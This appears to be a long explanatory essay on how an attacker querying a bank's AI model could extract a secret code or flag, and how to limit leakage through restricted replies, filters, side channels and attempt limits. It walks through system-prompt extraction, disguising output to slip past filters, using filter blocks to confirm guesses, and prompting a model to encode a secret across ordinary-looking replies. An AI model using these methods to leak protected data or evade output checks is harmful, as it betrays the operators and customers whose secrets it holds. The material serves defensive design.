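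At 60 trials per second, a programmer could have collected about 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, compared with about 24 by plain guessing. An alarm after three failed guesses in a row would not have stopped this, because the attacker could guess just before the customer's own successful logins, which reset the count. Bond and Zieliński ran the attack successfully on a real IBM module. Their lasting remedy was for the module to accept only tables the bank had authorised, so that callers could not choose what each query tested. An AI system's code checker would have the same flaw if it let the model supply a search pattern instead of a complete code.

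A secret is harder to protect when each reply carries more information. Machine learning competitions often keep the correct answers to a test secret and show contestants only a score. In 2017 the competition site Kaggle ran a contest to sort cervical scans into three classes. Contestants submitted a probability for each class of each image, and Kaggle returned a score called log-loss, calculated over all 512 hidden labels. Log-loss is the average, over all images, of minus the logarithm of the probability the contestant gave to the correct class.

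An attacker can choose the probabilities so that the score reveals the labels. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives an example with two images. The first image adds 2 to the total if it belongs to class one and 1 if it belongs to class two, while the second adds 8 or 4. Either image adds less than 1 if it belongs to class three. A reported average of 3 means a total of 6, and only 2 + 4 makes 6, so the first image belongs to class one and the second to class two.

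Whitehill used this method to extract up to six labels per query. Six labels with three classes have 729 possible combinations, so one score could carry 9.5 bits. For seven labels, he found no probabilities that kept the possible scores far enough apart. After 98 queries, within the site's limit of five per day, he had all 512 labels and a perfect score. He ranked fourth of 848 contestants without training a model on any scans. When the organisers scored everyone on a larger set that included unseen images, he fell to 225th.

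The full list of 512 labels is a long secret, at about 811 bits, but the attacker never has to guess it all at once. The score lets him work on six labels at a time and keep what he finds. The same applies to any long secret that a guard checks in pieces.

In principle, a single score can reveal all the labels. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) shows this for any number of test points, and Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, show it for any finite number of classes. For example, if each yes-or-no label can add a different power of two to the total (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), every total corresponds to exactly one set of labels. This requires a very precise score, because each further label doubles the number of totals that the score has to distinguish. With 512 labels, the score would need more than 150 decimal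 digits, which is more than any leaderboard prints. Aggarwal and colleagues also describe attacks that work with limited precision and with noise added to the scores.

In *AuditLock*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured the trade-off between the precision of answers and their number. They consider a statistical office that tests artificial data against a protected sample of real records. An analyst knows which people are in the sample but not their yes-or-no labels, and may ask for averages. In each query, the analyst gives every record a random plus or minus sign and reads the resulting average. With n records, n such answers form a system of equations that almost always has one solution, the list of labels.

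A better solver, which used the fact that labels can take only two values, needed only 0.55n to 0.6n answers, or 220 to 240 for a sample of 400 records. Moderate rounding did little to stop it: rounding the averages to steps of 0.015 raised the number of answers needed to about 280. When the averages were rounded to steps of 0.05, or given random noise of about 0.015, the solver recovered the labels exactly in at most one trial in twenty, even after 480 answers. Opoku and Banahene conclude that what matters is the precision of the answers times their number, and they advise treating a sample as used up after about n/2 answers at full precision.

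That advice is too generous if the analyst can choose the weights. If the weights are powers of two and the answer isn't rounded at all, one answer reveals every label, just as one log-loss score does. Even if the weights can only be plus or minus one, the transcript rule excludes complete recovery only for 46 or fewer answers, since each answer is one of 401 possible averages and 401^47 exceeds 2^400. The rule doesn't show whether anyone could find the labels from so few answers in practice. A limit that prevents exact recovery can also still reveal most of the labels. In the simulations with a simpler solver, 200 answers never gave the full list but did give 84% of the labels.

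### What it costs to show more

Besides the answer, some language model services show the model's thinking process (the reasoning it writes before it answers) or the probabilities from which it picked each word. Kaneko and Baldwin tested how much these extras help an attacker on seven models, all since overtaken by newer ones: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacker tried to extract system prompts, get harmful answers, or recover text that the model had been trained to forget. The attacker saw either the answer alone or the answer with the thinking process, the probabilities, or both.

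A successful attack took roughly a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the full thinking process. Making the models' choice of words less random reduced the leakage and made attacks longer.

Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated how many bits each query leaked and plotted this against the number of queries needed, using logarithmic scales for both. If doubling the leakage halves the number of queries, the points fall on a line with slope −1. For adaptive attacks, the fitted slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 across the seven models. For attacks with a fixed set of reworded prompts, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so those attackers gained little or nothing from the extra leakage.

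These figures don't carry over directly to a six-digit code. The study measured how many bits a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeds, not about the digits. It also counted a prompt as extracted if the recovered text was about 80% similar to the original, and a text could pass that test with every digit of the code wrong. The attacks stopped at 2,000 queries, so a leak that appears once in ten thousand conversations would rarely have shown up. The experiments do support counting a visible thinking process or a list of word probabilities as part of what the attacker observes, and it may be the largest part.

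### A lower bound that fails

Alongside the experiments, Kaneko and Baldwin state a theorem. To bring the chance of error down to ε, it says, any attacker needs at least

log2(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most that one query can leak, in bits. A builder would like to have such a formula, because it would turn a measured leakage into a safe number of queries. Unfortunately it is wrong.

The fraud flag is a counterexample to the formula. Suppose half of all accounts are under review and the assistant truthfully says whether this one is. The reply leaks one bit. For an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of error, the formula requires at least seven queries, but one query reveals the flag with certainty. The formula also fails when the answers are noisy. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the formula requires thirteen queries, but the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of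 the time.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result on how much information it takes to keep errors rare. It implies that the total leakage is at least the attacker's initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that an error rate of ε still permits. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that the permitted uncertainty is less than log2(1/ε), and conclude that the total leakage is at least log2(1/ε). Their argument shows only that the leakage is at least the initial uncertainty minus log2(1/ε), which is a much weaker statement.

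The paper also contains a version for K equally likely candidates that does follow from Fano's inequality:

((1 − ε) log2 K − 1) / I.

For the six-digit code and a 5% error, the top line of the Fano version is 17.9, compared with 4.3 in the faulty formula. The faulty formula therefore happens to hold for the code at that error rate, though it understates the attacker's work. For the flag, it overstates the attacker's work, which is the dangerous error. The Fano version gives a negative number for the flag, so it correctly guarantees no protection.

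The slopes near −1 are consistent with both formulas, because both have I in the denominator. Testing a set of attacks also can't confirm a minimum, since an untried attack may be better.

### Replies that look harmless one at a time

Even the Fano version holds for adaptive attacks only if I is the largest leakage under any belief the attacker could reach. Kaneko and Baldwin take the largest value over all questions, but only for the attacker's initial belief. The difference matters for a help desk that tells anyone who asks the first digit of a six-digit code, and reads out the other five to anyone who can quote the first.

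At the start, asking for the reminder leaks 3.3 bits, while quoting a guessed first digit leaks 2.1 bits on average because the guess is usually wrong. With I = 3.3, the Fano version gives a minimum of six queries for near-certainty. But the attacker needs only two, because asking for the reminder reveals the first digit, and quoting that digit once it is known leaks another 16.6 bits. With I = 16.6, the formula correctly gives two.

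Taking the worst case over all beliefs is safe, but it can make the result nearly useless. An attacker who has narrowed the code down to two candidates learns a full bit from "is it X?", so I is 1 even for the plain checker. The Fano version then shows only that the attacker needs at least 18 queries for a 5% error, while the transcript rule shows that the attacker needs at least 949,999. Counting transcripts works better when a program limits the replies to a short list, and the Fano version is more useful when replies are noisy and the builder can cap how much each one leaks.

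Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, give a more extreme example of how statistics about single replies don't determine the number of queries an attack needs. They study backdoors in image classifiers, which are planted patterns that make a classifier return a particular label. An inspector knows which classifiers are possible, but not which one they are querying, and has to find the planted pattern. In each query, the inspector puts a pattern on an image and gets back a label.

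Hwang and Seok built two families of classifiers in which every query returns each label equally often, so a first reply leaks the same amount of information in both. In the first family, successive labels split the remaining classifiers in half. In the second, some classifiers can be eliminated only one at a time. With 24 possible classifiers, the best strategies need four queries in the first family and seven in the second. With 48, they need five and fifteen, and the gap keeps growing. Hwang and Seok also trained real image classifiers that reproduced all 6,048 prescribed replies. When they reduced each reply to whether the pattern had worked, both families needed 23 queries for 24 classifiers and 47 for 48, because each query then tested only whether the classifier was one particular candidate. Their proof for the first family uses the transcript rule, under which q two-way replies can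 lead to at most 2^q different conclusions.

This doesn't quite prove that single-reply statistics understate adaptive attacks. For 24 classifiers, the best first query leaks about 2.05 of the 4.58 bits the inspector needs, which suggests a minimum of three queries, and both families need more than that. The risk comes from applying one system's result to another. If a builder found that one assistant withstood long attacks, and then allowed as many queries to a second assistant with the same single-reply statistics, that limit could be wrong by any factor. The help desk shows understatement more clearly, because its first-reply figures suggest that an attacker needs six queries when two are enough.

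Alvim (2011) concluded in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* that when secrets and visible outputs influence each other during an exchange, modelling the system as a simple noisy channel gives the wrong leakage, and the calculation has to include memory and feedback. For a small secret and a fixed list of questions, a builder can do that calculation exactly by working backwards. A set with one remaining candidate needs no more queries. For each larger set, the builder finds the question that leaves the fewest queries still needed after the worst reply for the attacker, then adds one for the question itself. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes computing an attacker's best strategy by this kind of backward induction.

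When there are a million codes and the questions are free text, there are too many sets to work through. The remaining option is to count transcripts, which gives a useful limit only if the possible replies are few enough to list.

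## Restrict what the replies can say

Output gating uses a rule outside the model to limit its replies to a list short enough to count. Stricter rules reduce leakage but also make the assistant less helpful to honest customers.

### From fixed replies to free text

In the strictest format, program code picks every reply from a short list. The bank's code checker needs only "accepted" and "not accepted", so five attempts can produce only six different transcripts. The bank can add "too many attempts, try again tomorrow" without revealing anything new, as long as this reply depends only on the number of failed attempts, which the attacker already knows. It can also answer a five-digit entry with "codes have six digits". These extra replies give honest customers some of the explanation they lose when the checker can say only "accepted" or "not accepted".

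The program has to pick the reply, because a model with the code in its context might be prompted to encode it in a series of replies from the list. Seven replies in a row, each chosen from eight, can form 8^7, or about 2.1 million, different sequences. That is enough to represent any six-digit code, and each reply would look ordinary to the bank's staff.

A structured reply is less strict. The model fills in a form, and a program checks each field before the reply is sent. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to actions instead of replies. Its model reads security alerts and can propose only six kinds of action, such as blocking an internet address or stopping a program. To block an address, the model supplies the address, and a program checks its format and writes the command. An attacker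 who manipulates the model can still influence the action and its target, but cannot make the model write its own command.

A field can leak part of a secret even if the program checks that its value is in the right format. Suppose the bank's appointment form offers eight topics, 50 branches and 365 dates. It can be filled in 146,000 ways, which is about 17 bits, so two replies could carry the code. A field for amounts up to 999,999 could carry it in one reply. The program should therefore fill in amounts and dates from the bank's records where it can, and leave the model only the fields that need judgement. Customers won't be able to get anything the form has no field for, such as an answer to an unusual question.

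The least restrictive format is free text that passes through a filter. Honest customers notice the filter only when it blocks something harmless. An attacker can still observe the wording, length and order of the text, and whether the filter blocked it.

### How text gets past a filter

A simple filter removes spaces and hyphens from the model's text, so that "482 913" and "482-913" both become "482913", and then searches for the secret. If it finds a match, it replaces the reply with a refusal. Many assistants stream their replies, sending text while the model is still writing. The filter then has to hold back the last few characters, or the user will receive five digits of a six-digit code before the sixth completes the match.

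An exact-match filter stops accidental leaks and the crudest attacks. It misses a code that is written as words in another language, has each digit replaced by a letter, or is given one digit per message.

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) tested a slightly broader filter, which returned an empty reply whenever the output shared five consecutive words (a 5-gram) with the secret system prompt. With this filter in place, attacks that asked for the prompt word for word failed completely on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model.

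The team then had three models disguise their output, either by putting a symbol between the words or by using a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. An extraction counted as a success if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt. These are averages over three sets of prompts:

| Model | Success without a filter | Success against the filter, with disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 68% | 0.1% |
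| Vicuna, 33 billion | 94% | 35% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 95% | 72% |

The more capable models got past the filter more often, plausibly because disguising text takes some skill. None of the three could apply the cipher properly, so most of the successes came from the inserted symbols. Three models from different families are weak evidence for a trend, and all are long obsolete. But the explanation suggests that such filters have since become less effective, because newer models are much better at re-encoding text.

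Translation also worked on commercial products. Zhang and colleagues obtained what appeared to be Bing Chat's system prompt by asking for it in Japanese, although the same request in English failed. They suspected that a filter was checking only for the original English text.

Newer attacks are even harder to filter. Fairoze and colleagues decoded a protected number from harmless lists, apparently by how rarely it appeared in them. An exact-match filter would have little to block in those lists.

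The filter can also be a language model, which can recognise disguises that a text search would miss. Koutidis and colleagues used one such filter to check their assistant's inputs and another to check its replies. The input filter blocked 189 of 200 hostile inputs, including all 15 that used an encoding called Base64, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless ones. Ten of the eleven misses came from a single collection of harmful requests, so an attacker who found one wording that worked could probably find more like it. Most of the hostile inputs were harmful requests hidden in log files, so the test doesn't show how well such a filter would spot a disguised code. The filters also raised the median response time on a single desktop computer from 0.3 to 14 seconds.

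### How a filter confirms guesses

A filter that blocks only the true code lets an attacker test guesses. The attacker asks the assistant to repeat 000000, then 000001 and so on. The model is unlikely to refuse, since it is only copying a number the attacker typed. The filter lets through every number except the code, so the blocked reply reveals it. The bank's limit on wrong codes never applies, because the attacker submits nothing to the identity check until they know the code.

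The attacker can test many candidates at once by asking whether a long string contains the code. A string of 1,005 digits contains 1,000 overlapping six-digit numbers, and 1,000 well-chosen strings cover every possible code. The attacker needs at most 999 replies to find the string that contains the code, then ten more to find the code by repeatedly halving that string's 1,000 candidates. The total is at most 1,009 replies, compared with up to 999,999 for testing one candidate at a time.

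*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) demonstrates this weakness in filters that stop a model from reproducing its training data word for word. If a model with such a filter writes a passage, the passage was not in the training data. If the model fails to write it, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may simply have preferred other words. To find out which, the attacker can repeat the passage many times in the prompt, which makes another copy by far the most likely continuation. If the model still breaks off, the filter almost certainly stopped it.

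They tried this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant whose filter blocked text that resembled its training data. They sampled changes made over the years to tqdm, a popular open-source project, and tested whether Copilot could reproduce each one. It could reproduce every sampled change made after October 2021, so the filter hadn't blocked them and none had been in the training data. The test gave several wrong results for older changes, but the break in October 2021 was clear and matched the cutoff date of other OpenAI models from that time.

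The other experiment was a simulation with GPT-Neo, an openly available family of language models. Debenedetti and colleagues built a filter that blocked every 20-token sequence in the training data. (A token is the fragment of text that a model reads or writes in one step.) They then added to the filter 1,000 private keys of the kind programmers use to log in to servers. The attacker started from the standard line that opens every such key, tried next tokens until the filter blocked one, kept that token, and continued from there. When a choice led to a dead end, the attacker backed up and tried another token. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries depending on the model.

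Nobody could guess such a key as a whole, but the filter confirmed it one token at a time, like a checker that reveals how many leading digits are correct. The researchers had put the keys only in the filter, not in the model's training data, but this didn't protect them. A bank that keeps the code away from the model and then adds an exact-match filter as a precaution would make the code easier to find than with no filter.

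Concealing the block doesn't help much. A filter can silently replace the blocked token with the model's next most likely one, but an attacker can still detect the block just by noticing that the copy is wrong. Differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one example can affect the model, doesn't help either, because the filter still compares the output with the original data.

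### Block by pattern, whatever the code is

The remedy is a filter whose decisions don't depend on the secret's value. For the six-digit code, the filter should block every run of six or more digits, and the bank shouldn't give the filter the true code. The assistant then fails to repeat 482913 whether or not that is the code, so the attacker learns nothing from the failure.

The rule also has to cover digits separated by spaces or punctuation, and numbers written as words. This inconveniences honest customers, because it blocks phone numbers, order numbers and dates such as 07/10/2026, which has eight digits. The bank can avoid much of this by having the model write a placeholder, such as "[order number]", which a program replaces with the value from the customer's record after the filter has run. The bank shouldn't make an exception for "numbers that are not the code", because an attacker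 could then test guesses by seeing which number is blocked.

The pattern rule keeps the filter from leaking the code, but it can't stop a model that has the code from leaking it. An attacker might persuade the model to write a long number if the code is above 500,000 and a short sentence if it isn't. The filter would block only the number, so the attacker would learn which half of the range contains the code. The attacker could find the code in twenty queries by halving the range each time. A filter that works independently of the code therefore protects it fully only if the text it checks is also independent of the code. That is true if the model doesn't have the code, but then the bank doesn't need a filter to protect it.

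### Probabilities, reasoning and error messages

Some services return word probabilities, which can reveal a bias toward the secret that the text would almost never show. Suppose the model would begin its answer with the code's first digit one time in 10,000, and with any other digit one time in 100,000. An attacker who sees only the text needs tens of thousands of attempts to notice the difference, but one list of probabilities shows it directly. Zhang and colleagues mention a study in which Morris and others recovered prompts by training a second model on such probabilities. Honest bank customers don't need these probabilities, so the bank should turn them off.

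The same goes for visible reasoning, which reduced the attacker's work even more than probabilities did in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments. Hiding the provider's separate reasoning text is not enough, because an attacker can ask the model to reason in its ordinary answer. In the Gemini transcript, this led the model to write out the code it was refusing to reveal. Limiting the model to fixed or structured replies prevents this.

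Error messages can also leak information. If wrong codes and expired codes produce different errors, an attacker can learn which guesses used to be right. If an error reveals that an account doesn't exist, anyone can use it to find out who the bank's customers are. The bank can give the same answer in every case, such as "The code was not accepted. Codes expire after ten minutes, and you can request a new one." Honest customers can still work out what to do next. The program should send this text directly to the customer, because a model that receives a detailed error from a tool may repeat the details.

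### Response time

A language model writes one token after another at a fairly steady pace, so the time it takes to answer reveals roughly how much it wrote. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) showed that response time can also reveal what the model decided. The researchers had models classify texts and explain the result, and the explanations tended to be longer for some classes than for others. The attacker could observe the encrypted connection but not read it. With GPT-4o, the attacker identified the chosen class 74.7% of the time from timing over the internet, compared with 86.9% when the exact number of tokens was known. The prompts included worked examples that made the difference in length larger than usual. GPT-4o is out of date, but newer models also write one token at a time.

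A bank customer can time replies in the same way. If the model sees the fraud flag and writes longer hidden reasoning about flagged accounts, the delay can reveal the flag even if every customer gets the same sentence.

Filters also add a timing difference. In Koutidis and colleagues' system, a request blocked by the first filter came back in about half a second, while one that passed all the checks took 10 to 15 seconds. They reported the longer wait as a drawback, but an attacker could use the difference to tell where a request failed, even if all refusals had the same wording. If the filter checks only the customer's message, the attacker learns something about its rules, which makes it easier to find a wording that passes. The delay reveals information about the secret itself if the filter's decision depends on it.

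The safest remedy is to send every reply after the same fixed delay. This barely slows the code checker, because comparing two codes takes almost no time, but it can slow a chat assistant considerably. In the filter experiment, 1% of requests took more than 32.9 seconds, so a fixed delay long enough for the other 99% would have more than doubled the typical wait of 14 seconds. The system would also have to cut off the slowest requests, and the attacker could infer from a cut-off that the request was slow.

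Random delays inconvenience customers less but give weaker protection. Suppose the two average response times differ by a tenth of a second, and the bank adds random delays with a standard deviation of one second. An attacker who knows both averages from practice can send the query 1,600 times, average the response times, and get the wrong answer only about 2% of the time. A script can easily send that many queries unless something limits the number.

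### Shared prompt caches

A prompt cache stores what the model has already computed for the beginning of a prompt. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the service reuses the stored result and answers sooner. When several customers share a cache, a fast answer can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a long random prompt, then another account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The team compared response times for the second prompt with those for new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them, unrelated users shared a cache. At least five providers made changes after the team warned them.

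Confirming a known text is easier than recovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover prompts token by token because they couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token. Each guess also entered the cache, so repeating a guess produced a fast response even if the guess was wrong.

By 2026, researchers had found a way around both problems in at least one case. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied relays, which resell access to many models and often send all their customers' requests through one provider account. The researchers relied mainly on the number of cached tokens that providers report with each reply, so they didn't need to measure time. At the relay OpenRouter, one account could detect another's cached prompts for 12 of the 28 model labels they tested. On one commercial route, they recovered eight consecutive tokens of a planted secret, which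 carried 16 bits in total, compared with 19.9 bits for a six-digit code.

Sun and colleagues compared each result with those from a second set of requests that contained only the attacker's guesses, to separate a guess's own trace from the victim's. The attack also needed precise token counts, stable routing and enough queries, so it would fail on many routes. The researchers warn against relying on these obstacles because nobody designed them as security controls.

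The remedy is to give every customer a separate cache. A bank can't leave this to the provider, because all of its customers reach the model through the bank's provider account and may share that account's cache. The bank can insert a random identifier for each customer between the standard instructions and any private data. The service can then reuse its work on the instructions, but two customers' prompts never match beyond that point. Sun and colleagues estimated that a split like this would raise costs by only 1.7–2.5%.

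A fixed delay for each reply may not hide the cache completely. *Mirage* (2026) describes the OptiLeak attack, which submits up to 50 candidates together and uses the order in which the answers come back. Some servers first process the request that shares the longest beginning with cached text, so the order can reveal the right candidate without precise timing.

### The length of encrypted packets

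Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length. When an assistant streams its reply, each packet contains one or a few tokens. Anyone who can watch the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi operator, can record the packet sizes. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used these sizes to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses accurately and infer the topic of 53%.

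In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied a narrower task, recognising when a user asks a model about the legality of money laundering. They trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing from 28 models, using 100 versions of the question and 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how few false alarms it raises.

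They also tried three defences. Against a model that resisted these defences unusually well, GPT-4o mini, none lowered the score by more than five points:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried it on. They also judged that random padding probably made the attack too weak to be a practical risk, at least with current techniques.

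Packet lengths mainly help a third party, since an attacker who is chatting with the bank's assistant already sees the text and learns little more from its length. But if flagged customers get a longer answer than others, someone watching their connection may learn about the review. The bank can prevent this by sending each reply all at once and padding every reply to the same length. This is easy with a short list of fixed replies but wasteful with free text, where every reply would have to be padded to the length of the longest.

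### Coarser scores

A competition leaderboard has to publish scores, so it can't limit itself to fixed replies such as "accepted". Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a compromise in *The Ladder* (2015). The leaderboard publishes a contestant's new score only if it beats their best published score by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is five percentage points and the best published error rate is 30%, a submission with an error rate of 27% leaves the published figure unchanged, while one with 21% lowers it to 20%.

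For 512 hidden labels with three classes, an exact error rate can take 513 values. By the transcript rule, a hundred submissions could then in principle reveal up to 900 bits, more than the 811 bits in the labels. With the Ladder and a five-point margin, the published error rate has only 21 possible levels and can never rise. That leaves about 2.9 × 10^22 possible sequences of 100 scores, or 75 bits, which is too little for any attacker to reliably recover all the labels. Blum and Hardt use a similar count to prove that the published error rate stays close to the contestant's true performance on new data, even if each submission depends on earlier scores.

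A fixed margin hides small improvements from honest contestants. Blum and Hardt therefore also describe a version without one, which publishes an improvement if it is large relative to the random variation between the two submissions.

The guarantee holds only if each label has a limited effect on the score. Log-loss breaks this condition because a single confident mistake can raise the score enormously, so the organisers would have to cap the penalty for each image. The Ladder also doesn't hide every label. An attacker who tunes a submission so that its score falls right at the margin can learn one label from whether the published score changes.

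The Ladder is nearly useless for the six-digit code. If the checker reports the number of correct digits only when it exceeds the previous best, an attacker can submit 000000 and then try the other nine values in the first position. The attacker keeps whichever value raises the score, or 0 if none does. Repeating this for the other positions finds the whole code within 55 queries. Each digit is a sixth of the score, so any margin small enough to report progress also reveals single digits. A code checker should therefore give no partial score.

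## Set the number of attempts

The bank has to limit the checker's replies to "accepted" and "not accepted" before it decides how many guesses to allow, so that the attacker must guess blindly. If the checker also answered "higher" or "lower", twenty guesses would be enough to find a six-digit code, and many attempt limits allow more than that.

### From tolerated risk to a number of guesses

If all N codes are equally likely and the attacker never repeats a guess, the chance that one of k guesses is right is k/N. A bank that tolerates a risk of δ per customer can therefore allow at most

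k = δN

guesses. If δ is 1 in 10,000, this gives 100 guesses for a six-digit code and a single guess for a four-digit one. These are totals for as long as an attacker can keep trying, not daily allowances.

To choose δ, the bank can work out what it would lose if attackers used up the limit on every account. With a million customers and δ = 1 in 10,000, it should expect such an attack to break into about 100 accounts.

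The bank also has to allow for honest mistakes, but customers rarely need close to 100 attempts. If a customer mistypes one code in ten, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of five failures in a row is one in 100,000. A limit of five would rarely affect a customer copying a code from a phone, and it would cut the attacker's chance to five in a million. Someone who has forgotten a memorised PIN will fail more often, but a higher limit helps only if they eventually remember it.

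Limiting a four-digit code to one guess is impractical because a single typing mistake would use up that guess. The bank can accept a higher risk (three guesses give the attacker a 0.03% chance) or make the code longer. Each extra random digit allows ten times as many guesses at the same risk.

### Codes that people choose

When customers choose their own codes, some codes are far more common than others, and an attacker starts with those. The bank then has to add up probabilities. If p1 is the probability of the most common code, p2 that of the next, and so on, the limit is the largest k for which

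p1 + p2 + … + pk ≤ δ.

*A birthday present every eleven wallets?* (Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson, 2012) gives the first published estimates of how hard customers' bank PINs are to guess. No set of real bank PINs was public, so the researchers started with two substitutes: 1.8 million four-digit sequences from passwords that leaked from the gaming site RockYou in 2009, and 204,508 unlock codes that the developer of an iPhone app had published.

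| Four-digit codes | Average uncertainty | Found within 3 guesses | Found within 6 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.3 bits | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| RockYou sequences | 10.7 bits | 8.0% | 12.3% |
| iPhone unlock codes | 11.4 bits | 9.2% | 12.4% |

Measured in bits, the iPhone codes look only slightly worse than random ones. But an attacker with three guesses succeeds about 300 times as often against them as against random codes, because the measurement in bits averages over all 10,000 codes and the attacker tries only the most popular. The code 1234 alone made up 4.3% of the iPhone codes. For a bank that tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000, allowing even one guess is 430 times too risky, so no attempt limit is low enough.

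Bank customers seem to choose PINs more carefully than that. Help Net Security's *Self-selected PINs aren't that hard to guess* quotes Bonneau on his team's survey, in which about 64% of respondents used a PIN without an obvious pattern. Another 23% used a date, and nearly a third of those used their own birthday, which almost everyone carries in the same wallet as their bank card. The team estimated that a competent thief could use a card from one in 11 stolen wallets if the bank allowed PINs such as 1234, and from one in 18 if it didn't.

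Banning popular codes therefore helps only partly. NIST recommends a list of banned passwords long enough to cover those an attacker would probably try before reaching the attempt limit. A general list can't contain every customer's birthday. A bank could compare a new PIN with the date of birth on file, but it would still miss a child's birthday or a wedding date. Assigning customers random codes avoids the problem, and they don't have to remember codes they use only once.

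### Codes that language models choose

The bank should pick the code with a random number generator rather than ask the assistant to make one up. For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The same 16-character password came up 18 times and three others came up twice each, so four guesses would have covered 24 of the 50. The passwords still looked strong, and common strength meters rated one at about 100 bits.

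Irregular estimated the strength of these passwords at about 27 bits by adding up the uncertainty at each character position. A random 27-bit secret has 134 million possible values, so an attempt limit would easily protect it. But the estimate is too high for these passwords, because the characters at different positions depend on one another. An attacker with a single guess would have had a 36% chance of being right. Even at the model's highest permitted randomness setting, the most common password still came up twice in ten generated passwords.

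In a follow-up, the security company GitGuardian collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, so an attacker with only a few guesses would have had much less success with them, though their passwords often shared the same fragments. The attacker may also need to know how someone asked for the password. GitGuardian's passwords from Claude Opus always began with a lower-case letter, whereas more than half of Irregular's passwords from Opus 4.6 began with a capital G.

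Model-generated passwords seem to be rare so far. GitGuardian classified about 28,000 of 34 million passwords found on the code-sharing site GitHub (less than 0.1%) as probably model-generated. It relied on statistical patterns, so individual classifications could be wrong. Neither study tested six-digit codes, but a model that produces some passwords much more often than others presumably does the same with numbers.

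### How attackers get more guesses

Even with random codes, an attacker can get around a limit of 100 guesses per account by trying many accounts. Making 100 guesses on each of 10,000 accounts gives the attacker a million guesses in total, with one success expected on average and a 63% chance of at least one. With customer-chosen codes, the attacker needs only one guess per account. If customers chose codes the way the iPhone users did, trying 1234 once on each of 10,000 accounts would open about 430 of them.

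Each customer's risk is still only 1 in 10,000 with random codes, but a thief usually doesn't care whose account it is. To keep the chance of any break-in below 1%, the bank would have to limit guesses across all accounts to a total of 10,000. Customers' typing mistakes could use that up in a few days. Eight-digit codes would allow a million guesses at the same risk, so longer codes protect against this attack better than a lower limit per account.

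Renewing the code can also give an attacker more guesses. If the bank allows k guesses per code and keeps issuing new codes, the chance of at least one success over w codes is

1 − (1 − k/N)^w.

Suppose each six-digit code lasts ten minutes and the bank allows five guesses per code. In a year, an attacker who can keep triggering new codes gets 262,800 guesses across 52,560 codes, which gives a 23% chance of success. The formula never exceeds kw/N, so the bank can control this risk by limiting the total guesses across all of a customer's codes to δN, instead of restarting the count with each code.

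A counter for each conversation or login session has the same weakness, because the attacker can start a new one. The attacker can also run several sessions in parallel to make more guesses before a code expires. Even a single counter for the whole account can fail if the program records a failure only after comparing the code, because it can check a thousand simultaneous guesses while the counter is still at zero. The program should therefore record each attempt before comparing the code, and process simultaneous attempts one at a time. It shouldn't leave the counting to the language model, because an attacker may be able to make the model treat a later attempt as the first.

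### The Microsoft login flaw of 2024

Microsoft made several of these mistakes in its login system. Users who had entered the right password could confirm their identity with a six-digit code from a phone app. *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass* (Hason, 2025) describes how researchers bypassed this step. Microsoft allowed up to ten failed codes per session, but the researchers could open new sessions rapidly and guess in many of them at the same time.

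The app showed a new code every 30 seconds, but Microsoft accepted each one for about three minutes to allow for slow users and inaccurate clocks. In that time, the researchers could make enough guesses to have a 3% chance of guessing a particular code. With a million possible codes, that is about 30,000 guesses, or 3,000 sessions of ten guesses each.

Hason calculates that an attacker would have a better than 50% chance of success after 24 such periods, or about 70 minutes. The formula for renewed codes gives about the same result, since 1 − 0.97^24 is 52% and 24 periods of three minutes take 72 minutes. But the calculation assumes that only one code is valid at a time. If Microsoft accepted every code for three minutes and the app produced one every 30 seconds, about six codes were valid at any moment. Each guess then had six chances in a million of being right, and an attacker would have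 reached 50% after about twelve minutes. Hason mentions that the extra codes would help the attacker, but leaves them out of the 70-minute estimate.

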